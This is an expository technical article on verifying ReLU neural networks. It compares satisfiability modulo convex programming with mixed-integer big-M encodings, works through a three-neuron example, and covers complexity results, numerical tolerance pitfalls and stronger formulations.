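# Satisfiability modulo convex programming for verifying ReLU neural networks, compared with mixed-integer encodings

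## Why verifying a ReLU network is a search over on/off patterns

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given range. Satisfiability modulo convex programming (SMC) is one way to do this for networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are simple switching elements common in modern networks. SMC divides the work between two older kinds of program, a SAT solver for true/false choices and a convex solver for equations and inequalities over real numbers. The usual alternative gives both jobs to a single mixed-integer solver. Both jobs arise from how a ReLU network computes its output.

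### The network and its phases

A feedforward ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies the function max(0, t) to the result t. In the notation of Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, a network with L such layers computes

tˡ = Wˡ⁻¹hˡ⁻¹ + wˡ⁻¹ and hˡ = max(0, tˡ) for l = 1, …, L, and then y = Wᴸhᴸ + wᴸ.

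Here h⁰ is the input x, the matrices W hold the weights, the vectors w hold the biases, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The output layer has no ReLU. Training has already fixed W and w, so only the input can vary.

Everything in these equations is linear except the maximum, which has two cases, called the neuron's phases. When t ≥ 0, the neuron is active and outputs t; when t ≤ 0, it is inactive and outputs 0. At t = 0 both phases apply and give the same output.

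A network with three neurons is enough to show most of what follows. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

- t1 = x1 + x2
- t2 = x1 − x2
- t3 = x1 − 1.5
- h1, h2 and h3 as max(0, t1), max(0, t2) and max(0, t3)
- y = h1 + h2 + h3

At the input (1, 0) the weighted sums are 1, 1 and −0.5, so the first two neurons are active, the third is inactive, and y = 2. At (0.5, −1) the sums are −0.5, 1.5 and −1, so only the second neuron is active and y = 1.5. At (−1, 0.5) all three sums are negative, so no neuron is active and y = 0.

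### The query

Suppose the property to verify is that y stays below 2.5. A verifier checks whether any input in the square violates it by giving y ≥ 2.5. This question, called the query, combines the set of allowed inputs, the network's equations and the negated property. An input that satisfies all three is a counterexample. The small network has none, because the maximum of y over the square is 2. The three evaluations above are consistent with this but do not prove it. Testing individual points can find a counterexample, but it cannot rule one out because the square contains infinitely many points.

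Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRINN*, write the query as a test of whether any input in one polytope (a region with flat faces) has an output in another. They also allow further convex constraints that tie inputs to outputs. If no input meets all these conditions, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. The annual competition for verifiers follows the same convention, with specifications that describe the counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Khedr (2023), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, reverses the labels, using SAT when a property holds and UNSAT when a counterexample exists.

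Much of the field is motivated by the robustness of classifiers. Suppose a network correctly classifies an image x′ of a handwritten 7, and every pixel may change by at most some small ε. The verifier runs one query for each of the nine other digits m, searching for an image x whose pixels all lie within ε of those of x′ and for which the network's score for m is at least as high as every other score. Both conditions are linear in the pixels and the scores. If all nine queries are unsatisfiable, no change of that size can alter the classification. Khedr and colleagues tested their verifier on queries like these, with 50 images, ε set to 0.02 or 0.05, and networks of 512 to 1,536 ReLUs.

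The other standard examples come from control systems. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, five possible advisories and 300 ReLUs. One property was that the network never issues "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. These networks were still a benchmark in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The same queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

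### One pattern, one linear program

An activation pattern is a choice of phase for the network's ReLUs. It is complete if it covers all of them and partial otherwise.

A complete pattern removes every maximum from the equations. For each active neuron, h = max(0, t) becomes h = t with t ≥ 0, and for each inactive neuron it becomes h = 0 with t ≤ 0. Each layer's outputs are then affine functions (linear plus a constant) of the previous layer's outputs, so y is an affine function of the input. This reduces the query to a list of linear equations and inequalities. Finding a point that satisfies them all, or showing that none exists, is a linear program (LP), which computers can solve quickly.

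Here are the eight complete patterns of the example, with the affine function to which the network reduces on each:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | active | 3x1 − 1.5 |
| active | active | inactive | 2x1 |
| active | inactive | active | 2x1 + x2 − 1.5 |
| active | inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 |
| inactive | active | active | 2x1 − x2 − 1.5 |
| inactive | active | inactive | x1 − x2 |
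| inactive | inactive | active | x1 − 1.5 |
| inactive | inactive | inactive | 0 |

The LP for the second row, for instance, is to find x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 such that x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 − 1.5 ≤ 0 and 2x1 ≥ 2.5. The query is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the eight LPs has a solution.

Solving an LP for each pattern is therefore a complete verification method, but a network with M ReLUs has 2ᴹ complete patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

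Many of those patterns correspond to no input. In the table, the row with only neuron 3 active requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, which together imply x1 ≤ 0, but it also requires x1 ≥ 1.5, so no point satisfies all three conditions. The lines t1 = 0, t2 = 0 and t3 = 0 cut the plane into seven regions, one for each of the other seven rows, though some of those regions may lie entirely outside the square of allowed inputs.

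Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use this geometry to get a better count. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons has on the order of nᵏᵈ regions, and their algorithm lists the regions layer by layer and solves LPs on each. This count can be far below 2ᴹ when the input has few dimensions. But ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, still gives 50³⁰, or around 10⁵¹, which is too many regions to list.

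### How hard the problem is in general

Probably no method can avoid the search for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP-complete problems form a large class whose solutions are easy to check, but nobody has an algorithm that solves any of them quickly on every instance. A fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

Their argument translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find truth values that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3, because 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if any term is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The negation of x is 1 − x. The network adds up the results for n clauses, and a counterexample is an input that makes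 the total n, which is a solution of the formula.

The catch is that a network's inputs are real numbers, and linear constraints can confine them to the interval from 0 to 1 but not to its two ends. Setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause evaluate to 1, whatever the formula. To exclude such values, Katz and colleagues added the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and required it to lie between 0 and ε. At x = 0.5 the expression is 0, which is allowed, so the requirement excludes nothing. (Requiring it to equal ε exactly does work.)

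Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found this step and the other half of the proof faulty, but repaired both, so the result stands. The other half is meant to show that solutions are easy to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it, but had not ruled out that the input might need an enormous number of digits. The repaired proof guesses the activation pattern instead and then solves one LP. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the phases, and the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

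Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the hard cases do not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Under that assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network after a small random error is added to each weight and bias, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues show that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under another standard assumption, that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

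These results concern the worst network an adversary could construct, and they don't establish how hard trained networks usually are to verify. Katz and colleagues could ignore many of the ReLUs in their experiments. A method's usefulness in practice depends on how many patterns it can rule out without checking each one, and current methods use a few standard techniques to do this.

### SAT solving, linear programming and branch-and-bound

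A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula, usually a list of clauses, and either finds truth values that satisfy it or proves that there are none. It sets a variable to true or false and works out which other values the clauses then force. When they force a contradiction, it backs up, and modern solvers also add a new clause that records the cause. Suppose the clauses include "not b1, or b2" and "not b1, or not b2". Setting b1 to true forces b2 to be both true and false, so the solver adds the clause "not b1", which rules out half of all the assignments, however many other variables the formula has. When a SAT solver is used to verify a ReLU network, each ReLU gets an indicator variable that is true when the neuron is active, so an assignment of all the indicators is a complete on/off pattern. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that goes in the opposite direction, encoding 100 random 3-SAT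 formulas, half of them satisfiable, as ReLU networks to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

Linear programming handles the real numbers. The oldest general method, simplex, dates from the 1940s and remains in wide use. "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast," the researcher Sophie Huiberts said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025). To check only whether a solution exists, simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break some of the variables' upper and lower bounds. It then repairs one broken bound at a time by shifting other variables. It stops when all the bounds hold, or when a variable is out of bounds and no permitted shift of the others can bring it closer. The second case proves that the constraints contradict each other. Linear programs are the simplest kind of convex program, a wider class that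 also allows certain curved constraints. No convex program can directly express that either one constraint or another must hold.

Branch-and-bound extends an optimization method to handle either/or conditions. To find out whether some quantity can reach 10, a solver drops these conditions and maximizes the quantity subject to the remaining constraints. This easier problem is called a relaxation, because it allows every solution of the original problem and possibly others. If its maximum is 9.4, the original cannot reach 10 either, and the solver discards the whole case without examining any combination of choices inside it. If the maximum is 11, the solver picks one of the dropped conditions, splits the problem into one case for each of the two alternatives, and treats each case in the same way. For a ReLU network, the natural split is on the phase of one neuron. α,β-CROWN, which won the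 2026 competition, is a branch-and-bound verifier.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it is usually solved by branch-and-bound. One way to verify a network is to write each phase as a 0/1 variable, use large "big-M" constants to make that variable switch the neuron's linear constraints on and off, and pass the entire query to a MILP solver. Sun and colleagues instead gave the phases to a SAT solver as true/false variables and the linear constraints to a convex solver, then alternated between the two until they found a counterexample or proved that none exists.

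## The mixed-integer encoding and how its big-M constants fail

Four linear inequalities and one 0/1 variable are enough to describe a ReLU exactly, provided its weighted sum t has known bounds. Suppose t always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The output h and the indicator variable b, which is now the number 1 for active and 0 for inactive, must satisfy

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ t
- h ≤ u·b
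- h ≤ t − l(1 − b)
- b ∈ {0, 1}

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) proves this by cases. If b = 1, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ t, which together with h ≥ t gives h = t, and h ≥ 0 then rules out negative t. The third inequality becomes h ≤ u, which always holds. If b = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ t rules out positive t. The fourth becomes 0 ≤ t − l, which always holds. The constant u is therefore just large enough to make the third inequality redundant when b = 1, and −l is just large enough to make the fourth redundant when b = 0.

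The MILP consists of these inequalities for every neuron, the linear equations for the weighted sums, and the constraints for the input set and the negated property. It has a solution exactly when the network has a counterexample.

### The triangle relaxation

A MILP solver usually begins by letting every b take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary LP. For a single neuron, this relaxation allows a pair (t, h) if at least one such b satisfies both upper limits on h. The third inequality requires b ≥ h/u. The fourth, after rearrangement, requires b ≤ (t − l − h)/(−l). A suitable b exists when the first of these limits does not exceed the second, which simplifies to

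h ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

With h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t, this cuts out a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU runs along its two lower sides. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) points out that no smaller convex region contains that graph, so the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation that involves only t and h.

In the three-neuron example, t1 and t2 each range from −2 to 2 over the input square, and t3 ranges from −2.5 to −0.5. Neuron 3 is never active, so h3 = 0 and the neuron needs no binary variable. The triangle relaxations of neurons 1 and 2 give h1 ≤ t1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ t2/2 + 1. Since t1 + t2 = 2x1, adding these inequalities gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so the relaxation lets y reach 3, although its true maximum is 2. One LP therefore fails to refute the query y ≥ 2.5, and the solver has to branch.

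Suppose the solver branches on neuron 1. With b1 = 0, h1 is 0 and y is at most 2, so the solver discards that half of the search without branching on neuron 2. With b1 = 1, the relaxation still allows y = 3, because at the input (1, 1) h1 is 2 and the triangle for neuron 2 allows h2 = 1. The solver then branches on neuron 2 as well. If neuron 2 is active, y = 2x1, and if it is inactive, y = x1 + x2. In both cases y is at most 2, so the query is unsatisfiable.

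### Where the bounds come from

Everything above depends on l and u, which must be computed for any neuron beyond the first layer. Tjeng and colleagues describe three procedures for doing this.

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation. To get an upper bound on a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound, then adds the results and the bias. In the example, this puts y between 0 and 4. Interval arithmetic treats the previous layer's outputs as independent, so it reaches 4 by adding h1 = 2 to h2 = 2, even though the first requires the input (1, 1) and the second requires (1, −1). The second procedure maximizes the sum with an LP, using the triangle relaxation for every earlier neuron, and gives an upper bound of 3. The third keeps the binary variables and solves a MILP for each bound. It gives the exact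 maximum, 2, but can take exponential time. If the solver stops early, it still gives a valid but looser bound.

The difference between the interval and LP bounds matters most when it settles a neuron's phase. If another neuron received the weighted sum y − 3.5, interval arithmetic would give an upper bound of 0.5, which leaves the phase open. The LP upper bound of −0.5 would show that the neuron is always inactive. Tjeng and colleagues call a neuron stable if the bounds settle its phase, and unstable otherwise. Only unstable neurons need a binary variable.

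The verifier MIPVerify tightens bounds progressively. It starts with interval arithmetic and solves an LP for a neuron only if the sign of t is still undecided. In the first layer it uses only interval arithmetic, because the inputs vary independently there and the interval bounds are exact.

They measured what each ingredient contributes on a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, whose pixels could each change by up to 0.1:

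| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Mean branch-and-bound nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.52 s | 1.91 |
| LPs from the start, without intervals first | 7.77 s | 1.91 |
| Bounds computed over all images, not just those near the given one | 57.96 s | 649.63 |
| One constant M = max(−l, u) in place of −l and u | 4,598 s | 1,279.06 |

The last row is striking because M there is the larger of the neuron's two correct constants, used in both places. Nearly all the extra time, 4,465 seconds, went into computing bounds. Presumably the looser triangles in early layers left more neurons undecided in later ones, and each undecided neuron needed more LPs.

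With good bounds, the number of unstable neurons predicts the running time much better than the size of the network does. On average, 121 of the 4,804 neurons in that classifier were unstable. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unstable neurons and took 136 seconds per image. The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,906 were unstable, and took 15 seconds. A network with only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds, and verification timed out on 16% of the images. These networks were all trained to be robust, which tends to stabilize neurons, and the largest one misclassified 73% of its unperturbed test images. The method would probably perform worse on ordinary networks.

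### A constant that is too small

The name "big-M" comes from the habit of replacing every u and every −l with one large constant M. Dutta, Jha and colleagues use a single M for all neurons in their tool Sherlock (*Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*).

If M is too small, the encoding excludes real inputs. If we replace u with 0.5 for each neuron in the example and keep the correct lower bounds, h1 and h2 can't exceed 0.5, h3 is 0, and y can't exceed 1. The solver then reports the query y ≥ 1.5 as unsatisfiable, although the input (0.5, −1) gives exactly 1.5 and (1, 0) gives 2. If we also replace −l with 0.5, the program has no solution for any query. The fourth inequality for neuron 3 then requires t3 ≥ −0.5, which forces x1 = 1, so t1 and t2 must add up to 2, but each can be at most 0.5. A verifier that relied on this encoding would report every property of the network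 as proved.

Dutta and colleagues ask that M exceed the largest output of any neuron, which, taken literally, is not enough. No neuron in the example outputs more than 2, but M = 2.1 would still exclude every input with x1 below −0.6, because t3 can fall to −2.5 and the fourth inequality must allow that value. M must be at least as large as the absolute value of every weighted sum, negative or positive. The estimate they suggest, based on the norms of the weight matrices, bounds the sums in both directions, so it should avoid the problem.

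### A constant that is too large

Choosing a very large M as a precaution would be safe in exact arithmetic, though slow, but solvers use floating-point numbers and accept values of b that are only nearly whole. The default tolerance is 10⁻⁵ in Gurobi, a widely used commercial MILP solver (*Tolerances and User-Scaling*), and in its rival CPLEX (IBM, *integrality tolerance*).

In the example, the input (0, 0) gives t1 = 0, and the network outputs 0. But the solver accepts b1 = 2.5·10⁻⁶ as zero, and with M = 10⁶ the inequality h1 ≤ M·b1 then allows h1 = 2.5. All the other constraints hold, so y = 2.5 and the solver can report a counterexample to a property that is true. The first LP can already return this point, since no constraint pushes b1 above h1/M, and the solver would then accept it as a solution without searching further.

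With the correct bound u = 2, the solver still accepts values of b1 up to 10⁻⁵ as zero, but this raises the limit on h1 by only 2·10⁻⁵. Gurobi's manual makes the same comparison for the constraint x ≤ M·y, where y is meant to be 0 or 1. When M = 10⁶, a y just under the tolerance allows x = 9.999, while M = 10³ limits x to at most 0.01.

Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but the query remains unanswered because the solver stopped before searching the rest of the space. If the solver wrongly refutes a query, the error is more dangerous because there is no input to check.

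Tightening the tolerance reduces the error but may not eliminate it. The smallest value Gurobi permits for *IntFeasTol* is 10⁻⁹, which still allows an error of 0.001 when M = 10⁶, and according to Gurobi's documentation, very tight values may add a lot of running time. CPLEX permits a tolerance of zero, but rounding can still leave small deviations. Instead of a tighter tolerance, Gurobi recommends its IntegralityFocus setting, which makes the solver work harder to avoid solutions that rely on the tolerance.

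A large M also weakens the relaxation. With M in place of both u and −l, the sloping side of the triangle becomes h ≤ (t + M)/2. For M = 10⁶, a neuron with t = 0 can output 500,000 in the relaxed problem. Unless the solver tightens the bounds itself, the first LP for the example lets y exceed a million, and fixing b1 = 0 helps little because h2 alone can still reach about 500,000. Any neuron whose b is still free can supply the missing 2.5. The solver can discard a branch early only if the phases it has already fixed contradict each other, as they do when it makes neuron 3 active. Otherwise it must check the patterns one at a time, which branch-and-bound is meant to avoid.

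Scaling matters too, because rounding errors do the least harm when the numbers in a problem have similar sizes. Gurobi advises keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude, but a network with weights around 0.001 and an M of 10⁶ spans nine orders. An example in the Gurobi manual multiplies or divides the columns of a standard LP by random factors, which in exact arithmetic changes nothing of substance. The original takes 1,022 simplex iterations. With factors of up to 10⁷, it takes 16,200, and the solver warns that its answer badly violates some of the constraints. With factors of up to 10⁸, the solver stops almost at once and reports that the problem is "infeasible or unbounded", though it has the same solution as before. In verification, infeasible means that the property holds. The example uses far more extreme numbers than a sensible encoding would contain, but it shows that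 bad scaling can also cause a solver to wrongly indicate that a property holds.

In an example this small, a modern solver would probably tighten an overly large M by itself. Before the search begins, solvers simplify the problem in a step called presolve, which the manual describes as quite good at deriving tighter bounds. Presolve would easily derive that t1 cannot exceed 2, but in a deep network the same deduction has to pass through many layers.

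### Does every M lose a solution?

Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2018), in *SMC*, the main paper on satisfiability modulo convex programming, make a stronger objection. They argue that SMC can express every mixed-integer convex problem, but that the reverse is false. Their example is the formula "not b, or x < 3". The big-M version is

x − 3 < (1 − b)·M.

For any M, the encoding loses the solution b = 0, x = M + 3. This assignment satisfies the formula because b is false, but the inequality becomes M < M, which is false.

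The algebra is right, but the argument works only if x is unbounded, because the lost solution moves further away as M grows. If x can never exceed 10, then x − 3 is at most 7, and M = 8 loses no solutions. The same is true of any continuous convex constraint g(x) ≤ 0 on a closed and bounded set, because g has a maximum there, and with any M at least that large, the constraint excludes no points when its switch is off. So on a bounded set the two approaches have the same expressive power, apart from some details about strict inequalities.

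Verification queries for ReLU networks nearly always have bounded inputs. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, and an aircraft's sensor readings have physical limits. Interval arithmetic turns finite input bounds into finite bounds for every neuron. Dutta and colleagues assume a bounded input set for this reason. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues do the same in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), and note that bounded inputs guarantee the standard conditions under which a mixed-integer program can represent a set. So the example of Shoukry and colleagues gives no reason to think that a correctly chosen M changes the answer to these queries.

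If an input really is unbounded, the objection applies to the ReLU itself. For any M, a neuron with t = M + 1 should output M + 1, but the encoding limits h to M. A Boolean formula avoids this, because when b is false the solver simply leaves the constraint x < 3 out of the convex program, and no constant is involved. (The convex solver still makes floating-point errors of its own.)

Bounds that are finite and correct but very loose are a more common problem. Suppose a network has six layers of 50 neurons, no biases, and equal numbers of 0.5 and −0.5 weights, and the first layer's outputs lie between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron in the second layer an upper bound of 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, and multiplies the bound by 12.5 again at every further layer. The bound reaches about 305,000 in the sixth layer, where the default tolerance could let a neuron that counts as inactive output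 3. Every constant in this encoding is valid, but the encoding has the same two defects as one with the careless M = 10⁶. LP bounds would normally be much tighter, but they take time to compute, and the triangles they rely on also get looser with depth.

### Indicator constraints

MILP solvers offer indicator constraints, which avoid the need to write M. An indicator constraint enforces a linear constraint only when a binary variable takes a given value, so for a ReLU one can write "if b = 1, then h ≤ t" and "if b = 0, then h ≤ 0". *Indicator Constraints*, from the manual of the AIMMS optimization modelling system, states that their main purpose is to avoid the side effects of big-M, and that they are generally not warranted where those side effects are absent. Gurobi's manual similarly recommends them when no tighter bound is available, since they may give more accurate solutions, though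 often more slowly.

Tobias Achterberg, a developer at Gurobi, explained in a forum thread, *How to transform a big M into an SOS constraint in Gurobi?* (2017), that the solver translates indicator constraints into extra variables, linear constraints and special ordered sets, which are lists of variables in which only one, or two neighbours, may be nonzero. If the implied M is small enough, the solver then converts the sets into big-M inequalities. Otherwise it can enforce them by branching, which removes the large constant but also the sloping side of the triangle. The neuron's constraints then put no upper limit on h in the relaxation until the solver fixes the neuron's phase. Indicator constraints therefore prevent the false counterexample but do not tighten the weak relaxation.

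### Stronger inequalities

Anderson and colleagues address the relaxation itself. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation in t and h alone, but t is a weighted sum of several inputs, and the triangle doesn't depend on which inputs produced it. At the corner (1, −1) of the example's input square, t1 = 0, and the triangle allows h1 to be anything up to 1. A convex region defined over x1 and x2 as well could force h1 to be 0 there, because a corner is not an average of other points in the square. Anderson and colleagues show that the error can grow with the number of inputs, reaching γn/2 for a neuron that adds up n inputs, each between −γ and γ.

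They call a formulation ideal if every corner of its relaxed region has a whole-number b. A textbook method gives one by making a separate copy of the inputs for each neuron, but the number of variables then grows with the product of the sizes of neighbouring layers. Their own formulation needs no copies. Consider a neuron with positive weights wᵢ and bias β whose inputs lie between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. For every subset I of its inputs, they add the inequality

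h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − b)) + (β + Σ wⱼUⱼ)·b,

where i runs over the inputs in I and j over the rest. (For a negative weight, the two bounds of that input change places.) The empty subset gives h ≤ u·b, and the full set gives h ≤ t − l(1 − b), so the ordinary encoding is a special case. The subsets in between supply the new inequalities.

For neuron 1 in the example, the subset containing only x2 gives h1 ≤ 1 + x2, and for neuron 2 it gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum, so a single LP refutes y ≥ 2.5 without branching. The LP bound is rarely this tight for larger networks, because the formulation is ideal for each neuron separately but not for the network as a whole.

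A neuron with n inputs has one inequality for each of the 2ⁿ subsets I of its inputs, and Anderson and colleagues prove that none is redundant. But a solver doesn't need to list them all. Given a relaxed solution, it can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to n by deciding for each input separately whether to include it in I. The solver therefore starts with the ordinary encoding and adds violated inequalities as it finds them. On 100 queries about a small digit classifier, this method took 174 seconds on average. Gurobi with its default settings averaged 1,233 seconds and failed to finish 79 of the queries within half an hour. On a larger network, Anderson and colleagues compared only the bounds available before any branching. Their inequalities improved the basic relaxation's bound by 15% in 8 seconds, while Gurobi's general-purpose methods improved it by 18% in 613 seconds.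 For the version with copied inputs, the solver could not finish the first LP in half an hour.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues later described the same region without b, so that verifiers with no binary variables can use it too.

### Fewer binary variables

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) starts from the identity max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2 and shows that whether an unstable neuron needs a binary variable depends on the sign of the weight that follows it. Suppose the solver is minimizing an output, and a neuron in the last hidden layer feeds into it with a positive weight. Minimizing the output makes h as small as the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t allow, which is exactly max(0, t), so the two upper limits on h and the binary variable b are unnecessary. With a negative weight, minimizing the output makes h as large as possible, so the upper limits and b are still needed. When the solver maximizes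 the output, they are needed for positive weights instead.

Each unstable neuron in the last hidden layer therefore needs a binary variable only for maximizing the output or only for minimizing it, which halves the number of these variables needed to compute both bounds. For a single query, the reduction depends on the signs of the output weights. In the running example, every output weight is 1 and the query is to maximize y, so both binary variables remain. Minimizing y would need none.

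For earlier layers, Xu and colleagues argue that no such reduction is possible unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, therefore computes bounds layer by layer. While it bounds one layer's neurons, the layer before is temporarily the last, so the reduction applies there. The tighter bounds then fix the phases of more neurons in later layers. Across several benchmarks, the new encoding alone cut verification time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP encoding. LayerABS cut it by up to 58.3% compared with MIPVerify, and by up to 66.7% compared with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier.

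Xu and colleagues write the standard encoding with a single constant, the larger of |l| and |u|, in both places. This variant was very slow in the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues, so an encoding with separate bounds would probably have been a stronger baseline than the one used for the 34.4% figure. Xu and colleagues' own encoding uses the same kind of constant for every absolute value it cannot eliminate.

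## Writing the network as a monotone SMC formula

A mixed-integer program has to express "if the neuron is active, then h = t" in arithmetic, so it needs u, l or M. SMC keeps the condition in logical form, and the query becomes a Boolean formula in which some terms are constraints on real numbers. Shoukry and colleagues determined which such formulas can be decided by solving a finite number of convex programs.

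### What the formulas may contain

A function f is convex if the line segment between any two points of its graph never lies below the graph. A convex constraint has the form f(x) ≤ 0 or f(x) < 0, where f is convex, or h(x) = 0, where h is affine. The points that satisfy such a constraint form a convex set, which means that the segment between any two of them also lies in the set. Linear equations and inequalities are convex constraints, and so is x1² + x2² ≤ 1, which describes a disk.

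An SMC formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Most clauses join literals with "or", where a literal is a Boolean variable, a convex constraint, or the negation of either. A clause can also be a pseudo-Boolean predicate, which is a linear condition on Boolean variables with whole-number coefficients. For example, b1 + b2 + b3 ≤ 1 means that at most one of the three variables can be true. A formula is monotone if it never negates a convex constraint.

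Shoukry and colleagues use two circles to show what goes wrong otherwise. Their formula has three clauses:

- b
- x1² + x2² − 2x1 − 1 ≤ 0
- not b, or x1² + x2² − 1 ≥ 0

The first clause makes b true, so the third requires x1² + x2² − 1 ≥ 0, which is a negated convex constraint. The point must then lie in the disk of radius √2 around (1, 0) but not inside the unit disk around the origin. This leaves a crescent with its tips at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both tips satisfy the formula, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), does not.

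In a convex problem, a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall. If a solver minimizing constraint violation reaches such a point and some constraint is still violated, the constraints contradict each other. This does not hold in general for nonconvex constraints, such as x² ≥ 1 with −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 2. At x = −0.5, x² falls short of 1 by 0.75, and every small step within the bounds increases the shortfall. A solver that stopped there would wrongly report infeasibility, since x = 1.5 satisfies every constraint.

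The direct ancestor of SMC, the solver that Nuzzo, Puggelli and colleagues presented in *CalCS* in 2010, handled Boolean combinations of nonlinear convex constraints and did accept negated ones. For a negated constraint, the solver tried to replace the non-convex region with a half-space inside it. Any solution it found this way was valid, but if it found none, it often had to return "unknown". Nuzzo and colleagues also defined the monotone formulas and proved that their solver always answers those correctly. In 2017 Shoukry and colleagues, including three of the four CalCS authors, built a method for monotone formulas alone. They added pseudo-Boolean predicates, new ways of learning from infeasible programs, and a result on how far the class extends. The main paper followed in 2018 with full proofs, and in the same year Sun and colleagues applied the method to ReLU networks.

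### Why one-way implications are enough

A SAT solver cannot evaluate x² ≤ 1, so Shoukry and colleagues replace each convex constraint in the formula with a new Boolean variable aᵢ and add the implication "if aᵢ, then the i-th constraint holds". They call the result the monotone convex expansion. The formula "(b or x² ≤ 1) and x ≤ 0.5", for instance, becomes

(b or a1) and a2, where a1 implies x² ≤ 1 and a2 implies x ≤ 0.5.

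The technique is older than SMC. The input language of the LPSAT solver, described in *The LCNF Formalism*, has "trigger" variables that each enforce a linear constraint when true.

The implications run in one direction only, so a constraint may hold even when its variable is false. Suppose the SAT solver makes b and a2 true and a1 false. The convex solver then receives only x ≤ 0.5 and may return x = 0, which also satisfies x² ≤ 1. This mismatch is harmless because a1 never appears negated, so switching it to true would remove the mismatch without breaking any clause.

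The general proof works the same way. Given a solution of the expansion, we can set every aᵢ whose constraint holds to true. Every clause remains true and every aᵢ agrees with its constraint, so the values of b and x also solve the original formula. Conversely, a solution of the original formula becomes a solution of the expansion if we give each aᵢ the truth value of its constraint.

The reverse implications would enforce this agreement from the start, but they would give the convex solver non-convex constraints, such as x² > 1 when the Boolean variable for x² ≤ 1 is false. One-way implications, however, would give wrong answers if the formula contained a negated constraint. For example, "x = 0 and not (x² ≤ 1)" has no solution, but its Boolean part is "a1 and not a2", where a1 stands for x = 0 and a2 for x² ≤ 1. The SAT solver sets a2 to false, which imposes nothing on x, so the convex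 solver returns x = 0.

### Which problems fit

Every assignment that satisfies the Boolean part therefore leaves a single convex program, made up of the constraints whose aᵢ is true. This is the first of the two main results of Shoukry and colleagues. Checking a monotone formula thus requires solving at most one convex program per satisfying assignment.

The second result is a converse. If a formula over Boolean variables and nonlinear real constraints can be decided by checking whether at least one of finitely many convex programs is feasible, then it has an equivalent monotone SMC formula. In the proof, each program j gets its own Boolean variable bⱼ, and the statement "program 1 with its variable, or program 2 with its variable, or …" is multiplied out into clauses. For three programs of ten constraints each, this would produce 2,197 clauses, but 31 are enough: one requiring at least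 one of the three variables to be true, and thirty of the form "not bⱼ, or this constraint of program j".

The method can exactly handle only networks whose activation functions have graphs made up of finitely many convex sets. The graph of a ReLU qualifies because it consists of two half-lines, each of which is convex. The graph of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, has no straight piece, so finitely many convex sets cannot make it up. A sigmoid network would therefore need an approximation first.

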